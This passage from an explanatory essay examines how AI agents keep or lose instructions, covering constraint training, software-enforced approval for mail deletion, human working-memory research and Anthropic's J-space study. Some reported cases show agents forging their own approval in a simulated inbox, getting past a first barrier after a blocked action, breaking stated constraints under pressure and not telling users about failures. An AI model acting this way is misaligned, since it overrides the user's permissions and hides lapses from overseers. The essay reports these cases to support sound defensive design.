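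These gains can be reconciled with Gong's finding that sharper attention barely improved performance on the n-back task. Sharpening multiplies all of a head's scores by the same factor, so it strengthens whatever the head already favours, including a lure. Steering instead increases attention to text that a person has chosen and reduces attention to everything else. This is closer to Gong's more successful intervention, which removed information about competing letters. Gong had to know which letter was the target, and steering likewise requires someone to know which text matters.

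A harness can locate the system prompt, but it usually can't determine which of the prompt's twenty rules applies to the next action. If it marks the whole prompt, SpotLight increases attention to all twenty rules and, by design, preserves their relative weights. This could help the model follow the rules when its context also contains 60,000 tokens of email, but it would do little to reduce interference between the rules.

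### Training on many constraints

If a habit from training outweighs a rule, further training can weaken the habit. Kutomanov describes two approaches. Models struggled with more than ten explicit requirements, and existing training datasets had at most ten per example. RECAST, a newer dataset, has examples with many more requirements, taken from real prompts, and training on them improved compliance with complex instructions. AdvancedIF used a reward for satisfying every criterion in a rubric, which raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 points.

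Rewarding a model only for complete success directly trains it to meet all the criteria at once, but if the rubric is long, a weak model may succeed too rarely to learn much. A model that meets each of 20 criteria 80% of the time, with independent failures, will receive the reward in only about 1% of its attempts.

*OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses reminders during training to give more detailed feedback. A student model attempts a coding task without reminders. If it succeeds, it trains on its own run. If it fails, the training system writes reminders based on what went wrong, some for the whole run and others only for the next step. A teacher, which starts as a copy of the student, then processes the same run with the reminders added. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. The finished model works without reminders, so it doesn't need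 the extra tokens they would take up.

With this method, Qwen3.5-4B solved 11.3 percentage points more tasks, averaged over three coding benchmarks. In a separate analysis of 200 tasks, the number of errors, such as ignoring tool feedback or making changes beyond the scope of the task, fell from 446 to 222. But these results compare the trained model with the original, and Luo and colleagues had also trained the student on 8,000 successful coding runs and 2,000 examples of following reminders, so the reminder-based stage accounts for only part of the improvement.

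Training can make a model better at following rules in general, but it can't teach it a wish that a user first expresses today. The mail assistant still needs the ban on deleting in its context, or a program that enforces the ban.

### Rules that software should enforce

A model that follows a rule almost every time may still be too unreliable if it must never break that rule. Suppose the assistant must not delete mail without permission, has an opportunity to do so at each of 200 steps, and obeys 99.9% of the time. If its lapses are independent, it has an 18% chance of breaking the rule at least once during the run. If it obeys 99.99% of the time, the chance is still 2%.

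A program can instead block every deletion until the user approves it. The approval must reach the program through a channel that the model can't write to, such as a button in the user's mail app. Searching the conversation for the word "approved" wouldn't be enough, because the agent could write an approval itself, much as one did in the simulated inbox.

Software enforcement works best when a program can recognise a violation from the action alone, and it matters most when the harm is hard to undo. Several of the mail assistant's instructions fit at least the first description:

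| Instruction | What a program can do | What still needs the model or user |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete without approval | Block deletion until the user approves the listed messages | Deciding what to delete |
| Never open attachments from unknown addresses | Compare the sender with the address book | Handling legitimate exceptions |
| Keep drafts under 150 words | Count the words and return long drafts | Shortening without losing the point |
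| Report the landlord's email | Send an alert for known addresses | Recognising an unfamiliar address |

A program can't check some rules, such as one about tact, so the model and perhaps a reviewer have to apply them. Approvals also take the user's time. If she has to approve forty deletions one by one, she may stop reading them, so asking her to approve a single list of all forty messages could protect her better.

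The block also has to cover every way of doing the forbidden thing. An assistant that can't use its delete tool can still delete messages if it can run commands on the mail server. After the GitHub incident at OpenAI, a developer shouldn't assume that an agent will stop at the first barrier. The safer design gives the assistant's account no permission to delete mail and has a separate program carry out the deletions the user approves.

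## How do these limits differ from those of human working memory?

Notes, reminders and checklists help both agents and people. People need them partly because working memory, which keeps information ready for immediate use, has a small capacity. Anthropic's essay on context engineering compares a model's limits to those of human working memory, and an early test of ChatGPT reported nearly the same limit as in people. If the two limits had the same cause, research on helping people remember would be a good guide to designing agents. But advice such as "never give an agent more than seven rules" has no basis if the limits only look alike.

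### Seven items or four

People who hear a list once can usually repeat about seven items immediately, a figure made famous by Miller (1956) in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. This limit depends little on how much information each item contains. People can repeat about nine binary digits or five short words, although the words contain far more information.

Miller concluded that the limit applies to chunks, units a person already knows as wholes. He described a colleague, Sidney Smith, who learned to read binary digits in groups of five and remember each group as one number, so that 11010 became 26. With this method, a person could repeat 40 binary digits, but these made only eight groups, so the number of chunks had hardly changed.

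Cowan (2001), in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, argued that seven is too high an estimate, because people silently rehearse a list and group its items. In tests that prevent both, for example by making people repeat an irrelevant word aloud, adults hold three to five chunks, about four on average.

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. When digits appeared on a screen one at a time, the longest sequence people could repeat averaged 6.88 digits. Every model, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, repeated sequences of up to 20 digits perfectly. Twenty seems to have been the longest length tested, so the models' limit is unknown. The digits were also still in the models' input, so a fairer human comparison would be someone copying from a sheet of paper.

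The limits of seven and four items apply to what a person can keep in mind at one moment, not to how many rules they can follow at work. An experienced secretary may follow hundreds of rules because she has learned them over the years and remembers each one when it applies. Miller's seven items are therefore not comparable to the mail assistant's twenty-three instructions, which are the full set of rules it has been given.

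### Slots, a shared resource or interference

Psychologists still disagree about why the human limit exists. The simplest theory is that working memory has a fixed number of slots, each of which holds one item. A common test shows someone several coloured squares, hides them, then shows one square again and asks whether its colour has changed. Suppose the person has stored K of the N squares, always answers correctly about those, and guesses about the rest. If H is the share of changes she detects and F is the share of unchanged squares that she calls changed, then

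$$K=N(H-F)$$

Subtracting F from H removes the effect of her guesses, because they raise both by the same amount. With eight squares, an H of 0.65 and an F of 0.15, K is 8 × (0.65 − 0.15) = 4.

However, the formula produces a number whether or not slots exist. Ma, Husain and Bays (2014), in *Changing Concepts of Working Memory*, argue that all items share a limited resource. When people try to reproduce a colour or an angle exactly, their answers become less precise with each added item, even from one to two. They can also remember one item more precisely at the expense of the others. In this theory, there is no number of items at which storage runs out.

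The third theory is that items interfere with one another, so that similar items blur together or a person remembers an item but not where it belonged. In *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?*, Oberauer and colleagues (2016) compared this theory with two others, decay over time and a shared resource. They ruled out decay for verbal material, found that the shared-resource theory had difficulty explaining several results, and judged that interference explained the most, though not everything.

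The same caution applies to capacity figures for models. Kutomanov's figure for GPT-4o mini, for example, depends on the chosen threshold. When Gong tested models on the n-back task, competing items did more harm than thinly spread attention weights, even though the weights look like a shared resource because they sum to one. Wang and Sun propose measuring a model's working memory by its resistance to interference instead of the length of its context window. They also cite 2009 research by Oberauer and Vockenberg suggesting that people can detach outdated associations before taking in new ones. Telling a model to forget old values had little of this effect.

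### A rule that people can repeat but don't follow

In most of these experiments, people have to remember items, whereas an agent has to act on instructions. The closest human parallel is goal neglect, in which a person fails to act on a requirement that she understood and can still describe.

Duncan and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the Frontal Lobe*, showed people pairs of letters and digits side by side and asked them to read aloud the letters on one side. Partway through, a plus sign meant to watch the right side and a minus sign meant to watch the left. Some people ignored the sign and kept reading as before, although they could state what it meant. This was more common in people with frontal lobe damage and in people who scored low on tests of general intelligence.

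In *Goal Neglect and Spearman's g* (2008), Duncan and colleagues found that people were more likely to neglect part of a task when the instructions as a whole were more complex. Making one part more demanding to carry out did not cause people to neglect another. The researchers suggest that people build a mental model of a task from its instructions, and that the parts of the task compete for a place in that model.

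Models behave similarly in one respect. The models Kruthof tested restated their constraints almost perfectly but still departed from them. However, they did so after several rounds of pressure for a more ambitious proposal, whereas Duncan's participants neglected a rule without anyone arguing against it. No evidence yet shows that the causes are related.

The 2008 result suggests a test that none of the studies of long instruction lists has run. In those studies, nearly every rule applies to the answer, so a longer list also means more work. Researchers could add ten rules about managing a calendar to the mail assistant's prompt, give it no calendar tasks, and check whether it breaks its rules about mail more often. If it did, instruction density would understate the load, because instructions that don't apply would add to it too. As a control, researchers would need to replace the calendar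 rules with unrelated text of the same length, since any added text might lower compliance.

### Did early chatbots have a human capacity?

The claim that a chatbot's limit matches the human one comes from the n-back task. In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2024) sent GPT-3.5 Turbo sequences of 24 letters, one letter per message, and asked it to mark each letter that matched the one n positions earlier. They ran 50 sequences each for 1-back, 2-back and 3-back. The model's d′, which measures how well it told matches from non-matches, fell to about 1 at 3-back. The researchers had chosen a d′ of 1 as the threshold for capacity, so they put the model's capacity at about three. They used data from Jaeggi and colleagues (2010) to show that people also do much worse at 3-back.

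One of their results already suggested interference. In a spatial version of the task, the model tracked an X in a grid and did better when the grid was larger. A larger grid has more positions, so the X returns to an earlier one less often by chance. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (2026), a later study of models that process images, also found that interference caused failures in a spatial n-back task, which ordinary accuracy scores had hidden.

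Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, raised the more basic objection that a model that misunderstands the task will score badly however good its memory is. They asked models to name the earlier letter as well as say whether it matched, so that a wrong letter would show which task the model was doing. The table gives the percentage of letters named correctly.

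| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100 | 9 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 14 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 51 | 43 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 57 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 99 | 93 |

On the 2-back task, Qwen 1.5 14B kept naming the letter one position back, even after instructions and a full worked example. It never got two answers in a row right in ten short practice sequences with feedback. A person who did this would seem to have misunderstood the task. Gemma 2 27B started correctly, but about halfway through a sequence it was giving more 1-back answers than 2-back answers. When Hu and Lewis filled its history with 1-back answers, it became more likely to keep giving them. GPT-3.5 performed much like Gemma, so its supposed capacity of three probably reflects, at least in part, drift to an easier task.

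Misunderstanding the task can't explain every decline, though. Gong checked for it in 15 models and found that a different n-back rule fitted the answers better in only 14 of 90 cases, all from small models at 4-back or beyond. The other models got worse even though they were doing the right task.

Hu and Lewis also tested their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, at up to 10-back. It judged 83%, 78% and 72% of letters correctly at 8-, 9- and 10-back, and 90%, 90% and 85% when the prompt first showed examples of increasing difficulty. Always answering "different" would score 67%, because only 8 of the 24 letters are matches, so these scores are less impressive than they look beside human performance. The percentages are also possible only if they include the first letters of each sequence, which have no earlier letter to compare with. At 10-back, these make up ten of the 24 letters, and the correct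 response to each is "none". If the model got all of those right, it named the correct letter in about 26% of the remaining cases, or 51% with the graded examples. Both are well above the 5% expected from picking one of 20 letters at random, but they don't suggest that the model can do 10-back easily.

Newer results make the supposed match with people look even less general. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, all nine models were close to perfect on an n-back task that went up to 3-back. Oddly, these included Llama 3 8B, even though the similar Llama 3.1 8B did so badly in Hu and Lewis's test. The two studies may have presented the letters or collected the answers differently. Either way, the capacity of three was found in one model under one set of prompts and does not apply to language models in general.

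### Thousands of words but not four letters back

GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 listed words in a report, yet many models struggle to tell whether a letter matches the one four positions earlier. Part of this contrast comes from comparing different models, since the newest model in Gong's study dates from 2024. But the contrast also appears between similar models. Llama 3 8B repeated 20 digits without a mistake, while Llama 3.1 8B could rarely name the letter two positions back.

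The full text stays in the context in all these tasks, but they differ in how hard it is to pick out the right part. A model that repeats digits can find the ones it has just written and copy whatever came next. A model that has to include keywords can use them in any order, and every word on the list is different. In a 4-back task, only one earlier letter counts, and it changes with each new letter. The sequence uses just 20 letters, so the current letter often appears at other positions. The model has to link each letter to its position, which psychologists call a binding, use that link once, and then stop using it.

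People fail at 4-back because they lose track of the letters. Someone with the sequence on paper could count back four places, but the models fail even with the whole sequence in their input. Similar scores can therefore come from different problems, and a remedy for one, such as writing the letters down, may not help the other.

An agent's instructions can create the same difficulty. When the user has changed her word limit several times, the mail assistant has to recognize that the latest one is current. It may also have one rule for messages from clients and another for messages from colleagues. Even with both rules in its context, it still has to work out which one applies to each email.

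Wang and colleagues also tested models that couldn't look back at the text. Each model read the material, kept at most four labelled notes, and answered using only those notes. The researchers scored how closely a model's results matched the spread of human results, with 1 for identical distributions. On the digit task, this score rose by as much as 0.61. The four-note limit can't fully explain the rise, because a note could be any length and one could have held all 20 digits. Having to summarise probably explains part of it. Across the ten tasks, the notes often brought overall scores closer to people's, but the pattern of forgetting didn't always become more humanlike too.

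### Does a model hold anything it hasn't written?

A person can think of a number and keep it in mind without telling anyone. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether 17 models from 2024 and 2025 could do the same. The prompt asked the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without naming it. In separate runs, the researchers then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each. If a model settles on one number before the question and answers truthfully, its rates of "yes" must add up to 1, whichever numbers it prefers:

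$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(\text{yes}\mid\text{“Is it } i\text{?”})=1$$

A model that had chosen a number would have a total of 1 whatever the range. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, because they almost always answered no. A few came close to 1, but this doesn't show that they had chosen a number. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09 for numbers up to 10, but 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20.

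The reply "I've thought of an integer" appears to have been scripted, so reasoning models couldn't choose a number in their reasoning first. The test therefore shows that the models didn't choose one silently while reading, but it is weaker evidence about what they could do if allowed to write. When GPT-5.1 hosted a word-guessing game in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) and was asked about its secret word, it replied that it had none and would have to write one down to have one. This fits the test results, though a model's account of itself is weak evidence.

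Huang and colleagues' second experiment is less convincing. GPT-4o had to secretly choose an object and answer up to 250 questions about its size, weight and other properties. It contradicted itself in 86.5% of 200 games, which the researchers attribute mainly to the lack of a fixed object. But it still did so in 72.5% of games when the prompt named the object at every step and gave the correct rankings, so most of the contradictions must have had another cause.

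An agent may go wrong by relying on a plan it hasn't written down. If the mail assistant tells its user that it has decided which messages to archive but hasn't listed them, there may be no decision for the next step to use.

### Anthropic's global workspace study

Models represent some things that they never write, at least while they are producing an answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a small set of such representations, which they call the J-space. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, according to which many specialised systems in the brain process information separately and without awareness. In this theory, a piece of information becomes available for speech, reasoning and deliberate action when it enters a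 small workspace that all the systems share. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

To find the J-space, they looked for internal activity that makes the model more likely to use a given word, now or later. Let h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> be the running state at layer ℓ and token t, and h<sub>final,t′</sub> the state after the last layer at the same token or a later one. They measured how a small change in the first affects the second and averaged this over a thousand texts:

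$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Combining this with the matrix that turns the final state into scores for words gives one direction in the running state for each word in the vocabulary. The averaging separates a general readiness to produce a word from effects specific to one text. The J-space contains the states that can be formed by adding a small number of these directions, usually up to 25.

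The J-space contains intermediate steps that appear nowhere in the text. When Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the web-spinning animal has, "spider" appears in its J-space before it answers 8. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, it answered 6. Similar replacements produced the expected new answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions, so these intermediate steps help produce the answer, at least in most of these cases.

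### How much fits in the J-space

In one of two measurements of capacity, the researchers added word directions to an approximation of the running state until the next one improved it no more than a random direction would. The median in the middle layers was about 25 directions. Together, these directions never explained more than 10% of the variation in the running state beyond what random directions explained, so most of what the model represents is outside the J-space.

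But several of the 25 directions can reflect a single idea. After reading only the word "shark", the model also had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" in its J-space. The second measurement therefore used lists of 80 words. At each comma, a word counted as present if it was among the 25 strongest in at least one of the middle layers. In lists of unrelated words, about six of the words read so far were present at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was present after a few items, including words that the model hadn't reached yet. When the list changed category, the old words disappeared from the J-space within a few items.

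This resembles chunking, since related words take up less room than unrelated ones. But the model was probably representing the category rather than storing each word in it, because it couldn't have stored words it hadn't read. Smith's method of grouping digits, by contrast, preserved every digit.

The figure of six depends on the cutoff of 25 and on counting a word that appears in any layer, so its position between Cowan's four and Miller's seven may be a coincidence. Miller suspected the same of the sevens in his own data. A word that leaves the J-space is still in the text, so the model can use it again. Much like Cowan's limit, this one applies to what is active at one moment, so we can't infer from it how many instructions a model can follow over a whole answer.

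Sonnet 4.5 could also hold a concept in its J-space on request. When asked to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it had "orange" in its J-space but wrote only the sentence. It could hold two concepts at once, but had trouble doing multi-step arithmetic while holding a concept. People have similar trouble doing two demanding tasks at once.

### What the model loses without it

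Gurnee and colleagues tested what the J-space is for by removing the ten strongest word directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to output. They did this in a narrow, medium or wide range of layers and tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks.

| Hardly affected, even with the widest removal | Fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Judging sentiment and grammar | Questions that need two steps of reasoning |
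| Multiple-choice questions | Open trivia questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summaries and translation |
| Picking the odd one out | Analogies, simple ciphers and sonnets |

Accuracy on the two-step questions dropped to near zero. Accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Once it has written the steps down, the model depends less on keeping them in its J-space.

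None of the fourteen tasks measures how well a model follows a list of standing instructions, so we don't know whether a rule has to be in the J-space to affect an action. In another experiment, a passage implied France without naming it, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier part of the J-space barely affected the model's ability to name France, but when it had to name a different country, it wrongly said "France" about five times as often. The model apparently needed an active representation of the word to avoid saying it.

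When a model was told to ignore a concept, the concept was less active than when the model was told to think about it, but more active than when it wasn't mentioned. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear. The model may have to represent what it must avoid, in which case some activity is part of obeying the instruction and not just a failure of control. No one has tested whether the same is true of a ban on an action, such as deleting mail.

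### Where the comparison with the brain fails

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the version of the workspace theory that inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they welcome the results and find several parallels. The J-space contains what the model can report, many parts of the network use it, and flexible reasoning depends on it while routine processing mostly doesn't. Anthropic invited their commentary, and they have an interest in their theory's success, but they also suggested experiments that could have counted against the comparison.

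Their objections concern how the workspace operates:

- **Entry.** In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. Their first draft noted that nobody had shown this for the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model mixtures of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about a third of the way through the network, the model settled on one country. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of a limited system, though not necessarily one with human limits.
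- **Capacity.** Twenty-five concepts would be far more than the three or four items usually estimated for people. They suspect that many of the 25 are aspects of one idea, which the list experiment supports.
- **Persistence.** Loops between brain regions keep information active after the stimulus has gone. A transformer has no such loops within a step, and each token passes through its layers once. The layers can imitate a short series of steps, and the text that the model writes provides a loop from one token to the next.
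- **Lasting memory.** A conversation doesn't change the network's connections, so the model has no memory of its own past beyond the text.

They also suggested testing whether the model needs the J-space to use earlier information after a gap. In one version, the first word of a sequence determines the last, and the number of words between them varies. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made it harder for the model to predict the last word when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. If this result holds up, it would be a closer parallel to human working memory than any count of concepts, because the J-space would help carry information across a delay.

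They overstate one contrast when they write that all past tokens are equally available to a model's attention. A model can draw on any token in its context, but it uses them very unequally. In Xiang's measurements, for example, a prompt's influence shrank with distance.

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the study's findings on an open model. His commentary appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the collection in which Anthropic also published the neuroscientists' response.

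### Point by point

The table compares people and models on the questions that matter most for following instructions. "Alike in behaviour" means they make similar errors, and "alike in mechanism" would mean the errors have the same cause.

| Question | People | Language models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do they keep, and for how long? | A few chunks, for seconds unless they rehearse | The whole text, until software removes it | Different |
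| Is there a fixed number? | Disputed; about four chunks without rehearsal | No fixed number of instructions found; about six unrelated words active in one model | Unknown |
| What causes loss? | Probably interference, at least for words | Interference in several tasks; also deletion by compaction | Alike in behaviour |
| Can they state a rule and not follow it? | Yes, as instructions become more complex | Yes, especially under competing demands | Alike in behaviour |
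| Can they rehearse? | Silently or aloud | Reliably by writing the item again | Different |
| Can they recover an item by looking again? | Only if they have notes or can ask | Yes, while it remains in the text | Different |
| Do they notice a failure? | Sometimes | Sometimes, but often without telling the user | Unknown |

None of the rows can be classified as alike in mechanism. Interference comes closest, since Gong's results fit interference theories of human memory. But those theories are still disputed, and brains and transformers could make similar errors through quite different processes.

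When a model holds "orange" in the J-space while copying a sentence, it may be retrieving the idea repeatedly, even though this looks like silent rehearsal. The instruction to think about fruit is still in the context, so the model can retrieve the idea at every token, whereas a person has to keep it active without that help. Researchers could test this by blocking attention to the instruction partway through the sentence. If "orange" then disappeared from the J-space, the model had been retrieving it from the instruction rather than rehearsing it.

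The models' clearest advantage is that they can look back at earlier text, but they can fail to do so, as GPT-4o often did in TriggerBench's long dialogues. Someone with a written checklist can have the same problem if nothing reminds her to read it. The agent also loses this advantage when compaction removes that text, and is then like a person working from incomplete notes.

It is hardest to say whether models notice their failures. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a short account of the study, reports that "damn" and "failure" often appeared in the J-space when Claude didn't manage to suppress a thought. This suggests that the model registered its lapse without writing about it. In Chattaraj and Raj's tests of outdated values, models also rarely expressed doubt about their wrong answers. A developer might detect signs like those in the J-space and stop an agent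 before its next step. But researchers would first have to show that these signs appear when an agent breaks a standing rule, and early enough to prevent a deletion.
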